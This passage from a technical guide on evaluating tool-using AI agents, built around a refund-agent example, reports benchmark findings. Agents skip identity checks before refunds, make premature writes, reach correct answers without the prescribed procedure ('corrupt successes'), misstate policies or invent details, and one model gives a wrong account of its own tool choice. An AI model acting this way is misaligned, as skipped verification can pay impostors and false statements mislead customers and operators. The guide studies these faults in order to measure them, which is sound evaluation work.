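Whether parallel calls are a fault depends on the calls. Two order lookups in one turn are harmless. An identity check and a refund in one turn are a violation even if the log lists the check first, so the position of a call in the trace is the wrong thing to compare. The tester should record the turn in which the model wrote each call and require that

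```
turn(verify_identity) < turn(issue_refund)
```

for calls where the later one depends on the earlier result. For calls that don't depend on each other, there should be no rule at all.

Whatever their cause, the violations in AgentLTL don't seem to show a fixed limit on what the models can do. When the harness blocked wrong calls and returned a warning, Gemma-4-31B passed 91.1% of the global order checks, up from 29.2%.

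Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is still unknown how much each contributes. The refund agent is more like the bank, with few calls, meaningful names and a rule that fits in a sentence. But if its harness allows parallel calls, the bank's reassuring result doesn't apply to it.

### Missing calls and premature calls

An agent that issues a refund without verifying identity breaks the same rule as one that verifies it afterwards. The two faults need different remedies, so the tester should count them separately. Anand and colleagues did this for six mostly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model attempted the 285 tasks five times. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because a required call was missing, 20% because the agent made a forbidden call, and only 2% because the agent made two calls in the wrong order.

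When these models broke a procedure, they usually skipped a step. These were mostly lookups, such as checking the inventory before ordering new hardware. One skipped lookup often made a run fail several checks, because the action that followed was then forbidden too. The percentages therefore describe checks rather than runs.

Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent made a premature write, meaning that it called a tool that changes something before any tool that only reads. These are some of the results, in per cent of runs:

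| Model | Cabin safety | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 36B | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 38.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.5 | 31.4 | 8.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.1 | 30.0 | 1.4 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 66.3 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |

Results differ as much between subjects as between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote first in retail but did so in more than a third of telecom runs, so a good result on one procedure doesn't carry over to another.

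A model can also score zero in this table despite skipping required lookups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6 36B made six lookups, found that the order couldn't be changed, and left it alone. Gemma 4 8B looked up the order once and then tried to change it, also in all five attempts. This doesn't count as a premature write because the model had read something first, but it had skipped the lookups that the manual required. For the shop, "read before write" is a quick first measure, but the rule has to name the specific call that must come before the refund.

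### Correct outcomes reached by a wrong procedure

Many benchmarks score only the outcome, including SOP-Bench, which has more than 2,000 tasks based on the written procedures of 12 kinds of business. According to Schabert and Peters, its original tests used agents that reason before each call, and Claude 4 Opus had a success rate of 72.4%, compared with 63.3% for the newer but smaller Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The best results for each kind of business ranged from 57% to 100%. These figures count correct final answers, so a developer can't use them to check whether the agent followed the procedure.

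Schabert and Peters reran the benchmark in July and August 2026 with four open-weight models and also examined the traces. In one set of tasks, which involved checking business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used none of the prescribed verification tools. The share was 48% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four. Across all the procedures, this happened in only 2.1% to 4.5% of runs.

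When the procedures were rewritten more clearly, with exact tool names, thresholds and words like MUST, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 60.8% to 82.6%. But the share of its correct answers reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because the text now contained enough detail for the model to infer an answer. Giving the model one step at a time almost eliminated such answers in the main test, partly because the server withheld each step until the model reported the previous one.

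The measure counts a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order, so a run that issued a refund before checking the customer's identity would pass. The true share of correct answers with a faulty procedure is therefore probably higher than the measured share.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such results "corrupt successes". They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with four attempts at each task. Of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes, 27% to 78% contained a violation, depending on the model and the setting. By the benchmark's scoring, the models succeeded in all four attempts on 18% to 58% of tasks. Disqualifying the corrupt successes lowered that range to 2% to 24% and changed the ranking of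 the models.

Those percentages cover much more than the order of calls, because a run also counted as corrupt if the agent misstated a policy, invented a detail, ignored a preference or left a question unanswered. Most of Kimi's violations involved breaking or misstating the company's policies. Mistral's were mostly false statements about policies or data, and GPT-5's were more varied. GPT-5 judged all three models, including itself, though people examined 131 of the cases. The study is good evidence that outcome scores miss violations, but it doesn't report how often the agents made calls in the wrong order.

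Huyut cites a similar result from CXBench, a benchmark of regulated customer service, where 80.1% of the runs that reached the right outcome broke the required process.

The shop can reduce the problem through its choice of test cases. For each rule, it can include a case in which breaking the rule also produces a visibly wrong outcome:

| Rule | Case |
|---|---|
| verify before refund | the customer fails the identity check |
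| look up before refund | the customer names a sum that is higher than the order's total |
| at most one refund | the customer asks again after the agent has already paid |
| notice after refund | the refund fails, so a notice sent beforehand would be false |

The shop also needs to test ordinary cases where the refund is due. In these cases, it can detect steps taken in the wrong order only by checking the trace against the rules.

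## How many runs to make and how to compare them

Suppose the shop runs two models once each on the lost-parcel case. Model A verifies the customer before it refunds, and model B refunds first. This shows that B can break the rule, but not that B breaks it more often than A. If both models verified first in 90% of runs, one run of each would give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). One run of each can also miss a real difference. If A verified first in 99% of runs and B in 90%, both models would pass 89% of the time (0.99 × 0.9).

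Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated runs of one model on one task. Between-model variation is the difference between models that remains after a tester allows for run-to-run variation, so the tester needs several runs of each model to measure it.

Using more tasks reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, in two harnesses and at two temperatures. With the same model and settings, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness. The models are old and the tasks were all in programming, but the same arithmetic applies to other models and tasks. With 20 similar tasks instead of 500, the scores would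 vary about five times as much.

Scores on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's three runs on the same task scored between 0 and 0.679, although the benchmark reset the software before each run. The shop also needs to reset its mock tools before each run. If the order record is still marked "refunded" from the previous run, the next run won't test the same situation.

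### Measuring how much traces vary

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines two measures for repeated runs. Tool sequence similarity compares the order of tool names in two traces:

```
similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer trace)
```

The edit distance is the smallest number of calls to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The table compares four traces with the correct one (verify, look up, refund, notice):

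| Trace | Edits | Similarity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up, verify, refund, notice | 2 | 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 | none |
| look up, refund, verify, notice | 2 | 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 | may pay an impostor |
| verify, look up, refund | 1 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | the customer gets no email |
| verify, look up, refund, refund, notice | 1 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 | pays twice |

For more than two runs, the measure is the average score over all pairs of runs. If one run produced the correct trace, another the early refund and a third the double refund, the pairs would score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.63.

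Similarity measures how much a model's runs vary, not how harmful the differences are. The trace that pays twice scores highest in the table, and a trace with its steps in a permitted order scores the same as one that issues the refund before the identity check. A model that refunded too early in every run would have a perfect similarity of 1. The order rules and the compliance score are needed to judge whether the variation matters.

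Argument consistency compares the parameter values at each step. It divides the number of name-value pairs that two calls share by the number of distinct pairs across both calls, then averages over steps and runs. If one run refunds 4000 for order A1043 and another refunds 40 for the same order, the calls share only the order number, which is one of three distinct pairs, so they score 1/3. Two notices to the same customer with slightly different wording also score 1/3. The measure matches calls by position, so an extra call near the start can lower the score for every later step.

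### Ten runs of six models

Yagubyan ran each of six models ten times at temperature 1.0 on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and collected 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69.

| Model | Sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different sequences in ten runs |
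|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

In tests of six models, all since replaced by newer ones, the final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. A test that requires identical text will therefore usually fail, even when the agent does the same work.

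Models were more often correct on tasks where they repeated the same sequence. Yagubyan found that combinations of model and task with a similarity of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. A difficult task could cause both variation and mistakes, so making a model more consistent might not make it more accurate. Low similarity is a useful warning when there is no answer key, but a model can also repeat an incorrect procedure.

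Yagubyan also concludes that clarifying a task improves consistency more than changing the model. The evidence is that argument consistency was lower on ambiguous tasks, with an effect of d = 0.74, while the choice of model had an effect of η² = 0.08. These numbers are on different scales. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, while η² (eta squared) is the share of the total variance that a factor explains. Both convert to a third measure, Cohen's f. Four of the 19 tasks were ambiguous, so:

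```
ambiguity:  f = 0.74 × √(4/19 × 15/19) ≈ 0.30
model:      f = √(0.08 / (1 − 0.08))   ≈ 0.29
```

The two effects are therefore about the same size. The model had a larger effect than ambiguity on sequence similarity. Ambiguity had d = 0.58 and the model had η² = 0.15, which convert to about 0.24 and 0.42 on a common scale. Much of that model effect probably comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which varied far more than the others. The evidence that ambiguity affects arguments is statistically stronger (p = 0.001, against 0.15 for the model), but it comes from four ambiguous tasks. The shop has good reason to write clearer instructions, but the study doesn't show that its choice of model matters less.

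### When a different argument is a different payment

The study found no clear link between argument consistency and correctness (r = 0.12, p = 0.31), and Yagubyan calls the variation benign. That is plausible for the study's tasks, where a model might search for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. The scoring also makes the result more likely, because it checked only key arguments, often against loose patterns, so much of the variation could not count as an error.

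None of the 19 tasks involved a payment or a medical dose. Refunds of 40 and 4000 cents differ in a single argument, as do doses of 5 and 50 milligrams. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of reliability tests on agents, reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation. It also reports that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order, which is a reason not to treat the 0.87 as evidence that the order is consistent.

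The shop should therefore measure consistency separately for the notices and for the order numbers, amounts and customer identifiers. In a single average, consistent wording in the notices could hide an inconsistent payment.

### Comparing traces across models

Yagubyan's averages compare each model only with itself. Two models could each score 1 by always repeating the same sequence, yet never use the same sequence as each other. To compare models A and B, a tester can calculate the average similarity for pairs of A's runs, for pairs of B's runs, and for pairs with one run from each model. Then:

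```
gap = (A with A + B with B) / 2 − (A with B)
```

A gap near zero means runs from different models differ about as much as runs from the same model. In the following invented examples, each model makes ten runs. Every run is correct, but in some the model verifies first and in others it looks up the order first.

| Runs that verify first | A with A | B with B | A with B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
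| A: 8 of 10, B: 5 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| A: 10 of 10, B: 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first example, a tester who compared one run of each model would find different traces half the time, but B's runs differ from each other at least as much as they differ from A's. In the second example, the models clearly behave differently.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the tester can randomly relabel the runs within each task as A or B and recalculate the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one. The same method works for argument consistency. However, this test doesn't show which model is better. For example, the gap in the second example is large even though both orders are allowed.

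### The chance that every run succeeds

A model with a high average success rate can still be too unreliable for customer service. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If a model succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight runs fails.

The pass^k for a set of tasks is the average of each task's pass^k, not the average success rate raised to the power k. Suppose a model always succeeds on one task and succeeds 80% of the time on another. Its average success rate is 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%, rather than 0.9⁸, or 43%. The gap can be larger in real results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks and had a pass^8 of 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would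 have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

The pass^k estimate also depends on the formula. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that if a model succeeds in c of n runs, (c/n)^k tends to be too high. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the first formula gives a pass^8 of 0.43 and the second gives 0.35.

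Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits tasks such as writing code, where someone can discard failed attempts, but not issuing refunds, where money may already have gone to the wrong person in a failed attempt.

The average success rate is enough to estimate how many customers will have a problem, provided the test cases resemble real requests. At 99%, a shop with 100 refunds a day can expect about one failure a day. Pass^k doesn't predict this number because it describes repetitions of the same task, whereas the shop handles different requests.

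### ThinkingBox: 507 workflows, 20 runs each

The largest set of repeated runs on work like the shop's comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models in ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft. Each model attempted 507 business workflows, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, 20 times each with MCP-compatible tools and a simulated user. A run passed only if it left the database in exactly the right state, and 30 workflows also had requirements for the final reply.

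| Model | Single-run success | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same single-run success rate, and the difference is within the margin of error. But Opus passed all 20 runs on almost twice as many workflows as GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra scored seven points below GPT-5.4 on single runs, yet it had far more workflows that passed every run, as well as far more that failed every run.

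For the shop, Astra's pattern may be easier to manage. A few runs would reveal most of the cases it can't handle, and the shop could send those to an employee. With GPT-5.4 or Kimi-K3, most workflows sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so a case that worked in testing may fail with a customer. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. On the 98 retail workflows, Kimi-K3 had the highest average, at 82.24%, although Opus's 80.71% was within the margin of error.

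Published pass^20 figures for ThinkingBox are not always comparable. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives 25.25% for GPT-5.4 (128 of 507 workflows). The paper gives 30.62% for the same model because it uses the formula that tends to overestimate. The counts in the table don't have this problem.

Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, whose wording changed between runs. Two language models checked a sample of the simulated user's replies and flagged 10.35% of those to GPT-5.4 as unsupported by the user's instructions, compared with 1.71% of those to Opus. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined, but the simulated user may still have made GPT-5.4's work less predictable.

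Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 77.61% left at least one wrong value in the database. Not all of these values came directly from a tool argument, but the figure is another reason to doubt that variation in tool arguments is harmless in business work. Most failures were also hard to see from outside, since 80.88% of the failed runs made a change and then ended normally.

By design, ThinkingBox accepts any order of calls that produces the right final state, so the shop can copy its practice of repeating runs but has to add its own rules about the order of calls.

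### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on what the shop wants to rule out. For an absolute rule, such as no refund before verification, the shop hopes to see no violations. But even after n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). After 60 such runs, it could therefore still be about 5%. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 runs without a failure (0.95⁶⁰).

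| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule is too rough for ten runs, so the table gives the exact figure. A run counts only if the model could have broken the tool instruction during it. A conversation in which the customer only asks about delivery provides no evidence about early refunds.

Comparing two success rates usually takes more runs than people expect. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent runs per model is:

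```
n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good.

| True success rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 |
| 95% and 85% | 140 |
| 99% and 95% | 280 |
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 95% and 93% | 2,200 |

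Ten runs per model can reveal a severe fault, but they can't reliably distinguish 95% from 90%. When the size of the test is fixed, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the smallest difference the test can detect. If that difference is larger than any the shop expects, the test may not be worth running.

### More cases or more runs

The 430 runs have to be independent, and 20 cases run about 22 times each don't meet that condition if the shop wants to know how a model will handle new requests. Repeating a case gives a better estimate for that case, but no information about the ones the tester left out. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M cases with N runs each:

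```
variance of the average = (variance between cases) / M
                        + (run-to-run variance) / (M × N)
```

More runs per task reduce only the error that comes from variation between runs of the same task. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

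Suppose the shop can afford 400 runs of a model that succeeds 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between cases. It could divide the runs in these ways:

| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1.5 points |

Running 400 cases once each gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether a case fails every time or only sometimes. A reasonable compromise is to run many ordinary cases a few times each and a short list of dangerous ones hundreds of times. The dangerous cases, such as an impostor asking for a refund, need more runs because the shop wants to know the failure rate on each one.

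### Pairing the models on the same cases

Both models should get the same cases. Otherwise, model A could look better than model B only because it got easier customers. Using the same cases also makes the test more sensitive, because cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose each model handles the same 100 cases once:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 85 | 9 |
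| **A fails** | 1 | 5 |

Model A succeeds on 94 cases and model B on 86. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give p ≈ 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. McNemar's test uses only the ten cases on which the models disagree, of which A wins nine and B wins one. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of these, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents (2026)* uses the same test on repeated runs, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds every time.

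Pairing can also reduce the number of cases needed. To tell a 95% success rate from a 90% one, the shop needs about 430 cases if the two models' failures are unrelated, because the models would then disagree on 14% of cases. If they disagree on only 8%, the shop needs about 240.

With several runs per case, the tester should first average each model's runs on a case and then compare the averages case by case, because run 3 of model A has no connection with run 3 of model B. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing and averaging can help on a programming benchmark with 164 questions. For typical models that answer about half the questions correctly, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

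Very small error margins are worth checking, because they may apply only to the cases tested. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on the 98 retail workflows in ThinkingBox before and after further training. The score rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, each with a standard error of about 4 points, but they give a standard error of only 0.8 points for the improvement. Their other figures imply that the 0.8 covers variation between runs but not variation from the choice of workflows. The improvement is therefore well supported for those 98 workflows but less certain for new ones.

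Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If the shop compares two equally good models separately on 20 cases, with a 5% risk of error each time, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It should choose the main comparison and the number of runs before it starts, and confirm any other surprising difference with fresh runs. Stopping as soon as one model pulls ahead has a similar effect, because chance will often put one model ahead for a while. The shop should also alternate between the models throughout the test, so that a change in a host's backend doesn't affect only one of them.

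## Finding out why two models differ

Repeated runs can show that model B sends the wrong refund amount more often than model A, but not why. To find the cause, the tester reproduces the difference, changes one part of the input and reruns both models. Both reruns are needed because a change can improve B without explaining why it differs from A.

### Changing one thing at a time

1. Find the earliest call at which the traces differ, and save everything the models received before it.
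2. Send the saved input to both models many times, and check that the gap is still there.
3. Rule out a backend fault, using the saved requests and raw replies.
4. Make one change, rerun both models, and undo the change before trying another.
5. Run the original input again at the end to confirm that the gap hasn't changed.
6. Try the change that closes the gap on new cases.

Suppose the customer's order cost €42.50 and `issue_refund` expects cents without saying so. These invented results show how often each model sends the wrong amount:

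| Change | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| wording: write "amount in cents" in the description | 1% | 15% | 14 |
| parameter name: rename `amount` to `amount_cents` | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| nesting: put both parameters inside a `refund` object | 6% | 22% | 16 |
| number of tools: offer 4 instead of 40 | 5% | 19% | 14 |
| history: remove the earlier conversation | 4% | 18% | 14 |
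| strict mode: switch it on | 5% | 21% | 16 |

Stating the unit in the description helps both models but barely changes the gap between them. Renaming the parameter nearly closes the gap, so model B probably relies more on the name than on the description. The tester can check this by making the name and description conflict, such as by naming the parameter `amount_euros` but describing it as an amount in cents, and seeing which one each model follows.

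Detecting a change in a gap takes more runs than detecting a gap, because four error rates are uncertain instead of two. The formula from the previous section becomes:

```
n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups) / (change in the gap)²
```

For the renamed parameter, the gap shrinks by 14 points and n is about 95 runs per group, or 380 in total. If no single change closes the gap, the cause may be a combination, such as a nested tool in a long conversation, so the tester has to try changes in pairs.

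The conversation history needs particular care because it contains the model's own mistakes. The makers of the coding tool Cursor warn that failed calls stay in the conversation and that accumulated errors make the model's later work worse. One early failure may therefore make a model look much worse by the end. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its history, the tester can give each model the history from one of the other's runs.

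Asking the model for its reasons is quicker but less reliable. In *When MCP is present, it always wins*, Sandoval (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 diagnose a failed software build. The model could use an MCP server, a command-line tool or direct web requests, depending on which of ten conditions it was in, and each condition had 27 samples. When the MCP server was available, the model almost always used it, even if the prompt told it to use the command line.

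When asked why it had used web requests instead of the command line, the model's explanation was that web requests returned structured data and needed no interactive login. But the command-line tool was already logged in and could return the same structured data. After Sandoval added these facts and some example commands to the prompt, the share of sessions that used the command line rose from 0% to 100%, though the model still preferred the MCP server where there was one. The explanation was wrong about the tools but pointed to information missing from the prompt, so a tester can treat such an explanation as a suggestion for what to change next. Sandoval added several things at once, so his result doesn't show which mattered.

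### Training as a cause

Finding the change that closes the gap does not explain why the two models respond to it differently. The main reason is that models are trained to use tools on different examples, through different interfaces and with different rewards. A schema that resembles the tools in one model's training may be unlike those in another's.

Training matters because models rely on it, along with the prompt, to fill in what a schema leaves out. Anthropic points out that a schema can't express when to include optional parameters, which combinations make sense or what conventions to follow for a given service. Companies also train their models on different tools for the same job. According to Willison (2026), Claude's file-editing tool searches for a piece of text and replaces it, while OpenAI's Codex applies patches, a format OpenAI has said it trains its models on.

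But a model's performance depends on more than its familiarity with the tools. The investor Tunguz cites a test by Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and 87.2% in Cursor's. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor's harness. If only familiarity mattered, each model should have done best in its maker's harness. But harnesses differ in more than their tools, so the test can't isolate the effect of the tool format.

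OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't look up which tools a closed model was trained on. They can change the model's input to find what triggers a fault. With an open-weight model, researchers can also alter its internal state while it runs to find what controls a behaviour. Neither method shows how training produced the fault or behaviour. They can also compare two kinds of training on an open-weight model, which shows what each kind can do but not which one a company used.

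### The invented fields in Pi's edit tool

A case that Ronacher published in July 2026 shows how far an outsider can get with a closed model. Pi, a harness for coding agents, has an edit tool that accepts several replacements in one call. Each replacement is an object with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field of their own:

```json
{
  "path": "refunds.py",
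  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "...",
      "newText": "...",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. Over repeated trials, the models invented many different field names, including `type`, `in_file`, `cost` and `oldText2`. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the two real fields were exactly correct. Older Claude models did not have this problem, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tried. He left out Claude Fable because he suspected that Anthropic's safety classifiers might switch him to Opus without notice.

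He could not reproduce the fault with a fresh request to edit a file. But when he continued another user's long session, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and turning on strict mode stopped the failures.

These observations identify triggers, but there is some uncertainty about the size of their effects. Ronacher doesn't give the number of runs. Reliably telling a 20% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 200 runs under each condition, so the halving is less certain than the effect of strict mode. If the true rate were still 20% in strict mode, 20 runs without a failure would occur only about 1% of the time. Strict mode also doesn't show why the model adds a field without it, because it blocks the field whatever the reason.

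Ronacher hypothesizes that the newer models add extra fields to tool calls because of how they were trained. He examined the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and found that it repairs many faulty calls. It accepts alternative parameter names, converts types and silently drops unknown fields. If Anthropic trained the newer models in a similar harness, a call with an extra field would still have completed the task and been rewarded, so training would have done little to discourage extra fields.

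He adds a guess about the names. Claude Code's edit tool is flat, with a file path, an old text, a new text and an optional `replace_all` field. A model used to that tool may expect room for one more field after the new text. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name each time. (Claude Code's tool also differs from the one that Anthropic documents for developers in *Text editor tool*, so outsiders can't easily copy the familiar format.)

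Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on a forgiving harness, is that the format itself is hard to write. Ronacher believes that Claude models write a simple text parameter directly but have to write a list of objects as JSON, with special codes for line breaks and quotation marks. The invented fields appear just after a long passage of this kind, where the model must either close the object or continue it.

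He did not test these explanations against each other, but several experiments could:

| Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|
| give Opus 4.8 a flat tool with unfamiliar field names | few invented fields if the nested JSON is the problem, many if unfamiliarity is |
| keep the nested tool and add an optional `replace_all` field | the model uses this field instead of inventing one, if it expects an extra field |
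| keep the schema and shorten the text to replace | fewer invented fields if the long text is the problem |
| train two copies of an open-weight model, one in a harness that repairs bad calls and one in a harness that rejects them | the copy from the forgiving harness invents more fields, if Ronacher is right |

Anyone with access to the model can run the first three experiments. Only the last one tests whether a forgiving harness can cause the fault, and even a positive result would not prove that one caused it at Anthropic.

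### One set of actions, 32 schemas

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models depend on the form of a schema. They wrote 2,748 requests for simulated devices and apps, such as thermostats and calendars, which supported 168 operations in total. They rewrote the tools in 31 ways. Software translated each call back into the original operation, so the tasks and possible outcomes stayed the same. A run succeeded only if the model carried out exactly the required actions. If a call broke the schema, the model got an error and could try again.

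Nine open-weight models ran with all 32 schemas, including the original. Two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, ran once with 13 of them in September 2026. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the schema. Each closed model's success rate varied by 32 points, and both did worst when the schema showed them a large catalogue of tools at once.

| Change to the schema | Effect on the nine open-weight models |
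|---|---|
| put arguments in a nested object, remove descriptions or reorder arguments | at most 4 points for any model |
| replace tool names with meaningless codes | Qwen2.5-7B falls from 54% to 27%; at most 3 points for the others |
| split tools into narrower ones | little change for most models |
| merge a domain's tools into one | from 1 to 79 points lost |
| merge them and put all arguments in one shared object | from 19 to 73 points lost |
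| require a call to open a transaction, one per argument, and one to commit | most older models fail badly; the newest cope |
| require a call that looks up a tool's parameters first | most older models fail badly; the newest cope |

For the shop, merging would mean replacing its four tools with a single `shop_action`, whose `operation` field says whether to verify, look up, refund or notify. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of arranging the arguments of such a tool. The flat version lists every argument of every operation side by side, with names like `issue_refund::amount`. The shared version puts all arguments into one common object. The separate version gives each operation its own object, and the model fills in only the one it needs. The last three columns give the change from the original schema in points:

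| Model | Original | Flat | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83% | −4 | −61 | −6 |

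The paper gives a median loss of 19 points for the flat version, although these per-model figures imply 17. The median hides the most useful result, which is that the better schema depends on the model. Gemma-4-12B fails every task with the flat tool but does almost as well as before with separate objects, while Qwen3-4B does much better with the flat tool. A benchmark using the flat tool would rank these two models in the opposite order from one using separate objects.

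Similar losses can also have different causes. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 70 points with the flat tool, but regained 69 when the researchers executed each invalid call as the operation it was evidently meant to be. The model had usually chosen the right action but called it by the name of its old, separate tool, which no longer existed. Gemma-4-12B regained almost nothing, because it kept repeating itself until it reached the turn limit. The shop can run the same check by reading the rejected calls to see whether each would have been correct under the old schema.

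The study also shows how easily a tester can change two things at once. Qwen3-4B scored 77% with the original schema, which listed only the tools for a single domain. It scored 70% with a schema that added a prefix such as `climate_` to the tool names and also listed all 168 tools. With all 168 tools and no prefixes, it scored 71%, so nearly all of the loss came from the longer list.

Simple nesting was harmless in this study, but the study didn't test the kind of nesting that might explain the fault in Pi. It nested only one level of short values, whereas Pi's tool takes a list of objects containing long pieces of code.

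In tests on four existing benchmarks, merging was again the most harmful change overall. The flat tool lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by only 1 point in the simulated tasks but by 67 points on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Part of that loss may be because the BFCL harness discarded invalid calls without an error message, so the model had no chance to correct them. Removing descriptions lowered the same model's BFCL score by 23 points, as the tools in that benchmark depend more on their descriptions. The shop's tools also depend more on theirs, since the shop's only order constraint is in a description.

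Simple trial calls did not predict these problems well. Six of the seven older models followed the rule to look up parameters first in at least 67% of isolated instructions, but completed only 3% to 29% of the full tasks under that rule. Running about 100 of the real requests ranked a model's schemas much more reliably than trial calls did. Ronacher likewise found that a fresh, simple request did not reproduce the fault.

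### Changing the training instead of the schema

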